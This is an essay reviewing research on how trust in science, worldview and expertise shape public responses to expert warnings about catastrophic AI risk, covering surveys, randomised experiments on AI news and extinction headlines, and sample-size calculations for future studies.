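Someone who worries little about AI may still change their mind when a leading researcher calls it dangerous. Opinion surveys measure how worried people are, which can differ from how they respond to a warning. The invented averages below, on a 0-to-10 scale of worry, illustrate the difference.

| | No warning | After a warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
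| Optimistic about science | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Pessimistic about science | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

A survey would correctly find that optimists worry less. A reader might then conclude that optimists ignore warnings, yet in this example they respond four times as strongly as pessimists. Let *T* be 1 for optimists and 0 for pessimists, and let *M* be 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for everyone else. The table then corresponds to

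worry = 6 − 3*T* + 0.5*M* + 1.5*TM*

A survey estimates only the coefficient on *T*. Palm and colleagues estimated something like it when they found that people who were optimistic about science were less concerned about AI. Whether optimists resist warnings depends on the coefficient on *TM*. Estimating that requires an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the warning, because people who have already heard warnings also tend to follow AI news and may differ from others in many ways.

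Researchers can randomly assign who sees a warning, but not people's trust in science or their science literacy. An experiment can therefore show that people who trust science more respond more to warnings, without showing that trust is the reason.

### Who counts as an expert

People may also judge whether someone is an expert partly by that person's conclusions. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* with about 1,500 American adults. All participants saw the same description of a fictional author, who had a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. They then read an excerpt from the author's book, which was randomly assigned to describe a risk as either high or low, and said whether they considered the author a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

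Hierarchical individualists were much more likely to call the author an expert when the excerpt played down the risk of climate change, while egalitarian communitarians were much more likely to do so when it stressed that risk. Similar patterns appeared for nuclear waste disposal and carrying concealed handguns. The cultural groups also disagreed about what most scientists believe. The researchers' explanation is that people are less likely to count scientists who reach unwelcome conclusions as experts, which biases their impression of scientific opinion.

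This kind of bias could mislead people more about AI than about climate change. Suppose a listener counts only half of the scientists whose warnings they dislike, but all of those who reassure them. If 97 of 100 scientists warn of a danger, the listener counts 48.5 warnings and 3 reassurances, so 94 percent of the opinions counted are warnings. If only 60 warn, the listener counts 30 warnings and 40 reassurances, and concludes that most experts are unconcerned.

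Prior beliefs could also explain the 2011 result, so it doesn't prove that loyalty distorts judgment. A listener might be 90 percent sure that a risk is low and think a scientist is equally likely to be reliable (right 90 percent of the time) or unreliable (right half the time). By Bayes' rule, this listener should think the scientist 62 percent likely to be reliable if the scientist says the risk is low, but only 26 percent likely if the scientist says it is high. A listener who was initially 50 percent sure that the risk is low would still think the scientist 50 percent likely to be reliable after either statement.

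AI could provide a cleaner test than climate change because fewer people have firm beliefs about it. An equivalent experiment would first measure participants' worldview, science literacy and existing beliefs about AI. Participants would then read about and rate a computer scientist with excellent credentials, who argues either that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity or that such fears are exaggerated. If worldview affected the ratings even among people with no firm view of the danger, their beliefs about AI would be unlikely to explain it, though more general beliefs about industry or government might.

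The experiment should also randomly vary whether the scientist works at a university, works at an AI company, or used to work at one. Participants would rate the scientist's expertise, estimate how many AI researchers agree, and say how worried they are themselves. Asking whether they agree with the warning would be a poor substitute for asking about worry. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that people may reject the Center for AI Safety's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war because they rank those dangers very high, not because they think AI is safe.

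No published study appears to have run this experiment on warnings of catastrophe. The theory of cultural cognition would predict only a small effect as long as AI does not strongly divide people along cultural lines.

### Experts who disagree

People who want to follow expert opinion have a harder task on AI than on climate change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so a journalist could quote the same expert either to alarm readers or to reassure them.

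Field's respondents fell into two loose camps, one that saw future AI as a tool people can switch off and another that expected it to develop drives of its own. The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Unfamiliarity with the arguments might explain their lack of worry, or people who find the danger implausible might not bother to read about it. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

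Larger surveys have not settled what experts think. Field reports that roughly 40 percent of researchers in the biggest survey, by the organization AI Impacts, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part, said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers considered the risk a concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on nearly 4,000 researchers and concludes that most were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI. That is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still focus mostly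 on other problems.

How people respond to a dispute among experts may depend on why they think it exists. Someone who blames incompetence or self-interest has more reason to stop listening than someone who blames the complexity of the subject. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, asked Americans to rate possible causes of disputes on subjects such as dietary salt and nanotechnology. The ratings depended more on attitudes and worldviews, including political ideology and belief in conspiracies, than on knowledge and skill. In earlier research they describe, better-educated people were more likely to blame complexity and expert bias, while less educated people were more likely to blame incompetence. If this holds for AI, education may change why people think experts disagree without making them trust those experts more.

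### Warnings from people who profit

Warnings about AI are easy to suspect of bias because the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement. Critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and suits technology companies, as Hoes and Gilardi (2025) explain in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

The best evidence on how science literacy affects such suspicions comes from three small experiments on other topics. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. The claims were about politically neutral topics, such as how high a bird called the northern black swift flies on moonlit nights.

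The researchers varied whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether they had a stake in the dispute. In an article about weight loss, for instance, the dissenter was a scientist at either a university or a maker of weight loss pills. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the scientist who made the claim and how much they believed the claim.

The samples were 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people of 22 nationalities recruited online, and 105 Australians recruited online. The table shows where the dissenter's characteristics had a larger effect on people who scored higher on science literacy. The online Australians took a test of scientific reasoning instead of the usual factual quiz.

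| Did literacy increase the effect of | Students | International sample | Online Australians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter's expertise on trust in the claimant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dissenter's expertise on belief in the claim? | Yes | No | No |
| Dissenter's conflict of interest on trust in the claimant? | Yes | No | No |
| Dissenter's conflict of interest on belief in the claim? | Yes | No | No |
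| Dissenter's expertise on trust in the dissenter? | Not asked | Not asked | Yes |
| Dissenter's conflict of interest on trust in the dissenter? | Not asked | Not asked | Yes |

The researchers had predicted all of these interactions, but only the one in the top row appeared in every sample. The evidence for the claim that science-literate people are the ones who notice conflicts of interest therefore comes mostly from the students.

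Among the online Australians, trust in the dissenting scientist fell from 4.95 to 3.96 when that scientist had a conflict of interest from working for the pill company. The conflict made no significant difference to participants' trust in the claimant or their belief in the claim, so they still counted the objection against the claim despite trusting the dissenter less. If people respond to disputes about AI in the same way, a company scientist who disputes an academic's warning could weaken it about as much as an independent critic would, even among readers who don't trust the company.

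When the head of an AI company warns about AI, the person making the claim is the one with the conflict of interest. The closest result, in the last row of the table, suggests that people who reason well about science will pay more attention to the speaker's stake. It doesn't show whether they will believe the warning more or less, because the conflicts in the experiments always gave the dissenter a reason to dispute the claim. An executive's warning may invite costly regulation, in which case it runs against the company's interest and deserves more belief. But it may also advertise the power of the company's product, or lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford.

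Reassurance from a company head is easier to interpret because it plainly serves the company, so science-literate listeners would probably discount it more than others do. They would probably also distinguish more sharply between executives with backgrounds in AI research and those with backgrounds in business, because sensitivity to expertise was the more robust result. These predictions come from experiments about birds and diet pills, and strong feelings about AI or its makers could outweigh the predicted effects.

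### Experiments with news about AI

Several experiments since 2023 have given randomly chosen people information about AI, but few used anything like an expert warning. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) studied 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel in March and April 2024. Half read about AI advances in language, medicine and dating, such as a program that detects cervical cancer and chatbots that act as romantic partners. The others read about non-AI advances in the same areas.

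People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. It was wider among women and among older, White and US-born participants. In medicine, it was also wider among people who scored high on agreeableness and neuroticism. Nikolova and Angrisani preregistered the experiment, but they had no theory for predicting which personality traits would matter and left that question open. The personality results are therefore better read as exploratory than as confirmed predictions.

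The experiment suggests that good news about AI inspires less trust than other good news about science. Similarly, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans rate AI scientists below scientists in general. Nobody in the experiment read a warning, so it cannot show who is moved by one.

Hoes and Gilardi came much closer to testing the effect of a warning. They recruited 10,800 people online, most of them American and the rest British, for three preregistered experiments in 2024. Some saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening human existence. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content.

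The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not significant after the correction. Reading the headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, which they still thought more likely than existential ones.

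A brief warning moves the average person by only about 7 percent of the five-point scale's full range. The article reports only this average and does not compare people by trust in scientists, science literacy or technical background. The headlines also present the danger as news, so readers do not have to judge a particular expert. In the 2011 experiment, worldview mattered when people made that judgment.

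### Expert forecasts and other warnings

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three short texts, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In each text, experts predicted that AI would be able to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text.

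Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but did not increase support for retraining programs, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the researchers suggested people found this date more believable. They offered that explanation after the result, and the experiment did not test whether people thought the experts credible, which is what trust in scientists should affect.

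In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, telling parents that unrestricted AI tools erode quantitative reasoning shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations among 993 respondents. On average, they had thought AI helped these skills, and afterward they thought it harmed them. The warning also increased support for collective restrictions but had almost no effect on demand for the tools. Parents who believe the warning may still fear that, without AI, their children will fall behind classmates who have it.

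*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk showed the least. This result only ranks the subjects, so warnings of extinction may still move people. A message that moves people also may not change which policies they support, as Menon and Zhang found with forecasts about jobs.

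### What is known about trust and technical background

Confidence in scientists seems to affect how people respond to good news about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the "gateway belief" model. In this model, hearing that scientists agree raises people's estimates of that agreement, which then changes their own beliefs.

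Messages about consensus increased support for AI research indirectly, through beliefs about AI and through hope. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and more through hope among people who were confident of it. This difference was a central question of the study. However, confidence in scientists' teamwork is not the same as trust in their honesty. A similar message about danger would also be hard to write truthfully, because AI experts have not reached a consensus on severe risk.

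Field's survey included a small experiment on people with technical training. Each respondent rated nine statements about AI safety, read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner that described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Respondents' beliefs did not shift significantly after reading the texts.

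With about 28 readers per text, a simple comparison between two texts would reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The ratings taken beforehand make the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found. Field gave the texts only to trained readers, and showing that training makes people harder to persuade would require giving the same texts to untrained people.

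People new to the subject may be easier to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, in which perceptions of risk shifted most among those least familiar with the topic. This is consistent with people giving more weight to new arguments when they have few prior beliefs. But the survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend. Familiarity with the topic also differs from technical training. Many of Field's respondents knew machine learning well but had barely encountered the arguments about catastrophe.

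No published experiment appears to have tested whether trust in scientists, science literacy, numeracy or education changes how people respond to an expert warning of severe harm from AI. Nor has anyone compared how technically trained and untrained people respond to the same warning.

Sample size is one obstacle. Suppose a warning raises worry by 0.35 standard deviations among people who trust scientists and by 0.15 among those who do not. With equal numbers of trusting and distrusting people, half of each reading the warning, the standard error of the difference between these two effects is about 4 ÷ √*n*. An 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent level then requires

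*n* = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 3,100

Menon and Zhang's sample was too small to compare how different kinds of people responded, especially as they divided it among four groups. Hoes and Gilardi had enough people across their three experiments, balanced their samples by ideology, and have published their data, so other researchers may be able to check whether liberals and conservatives responded differently to the extinction headlines.

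Such a check would be exploratory, because nobody predicted the result. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes. Comparing responses by four traits on all 19 would take 76 tests, and we would expect about four significant differences by chance. In a new experiment, researchers could avoid this problem by naming one trait, one outcome and the expected direction before collecting data.
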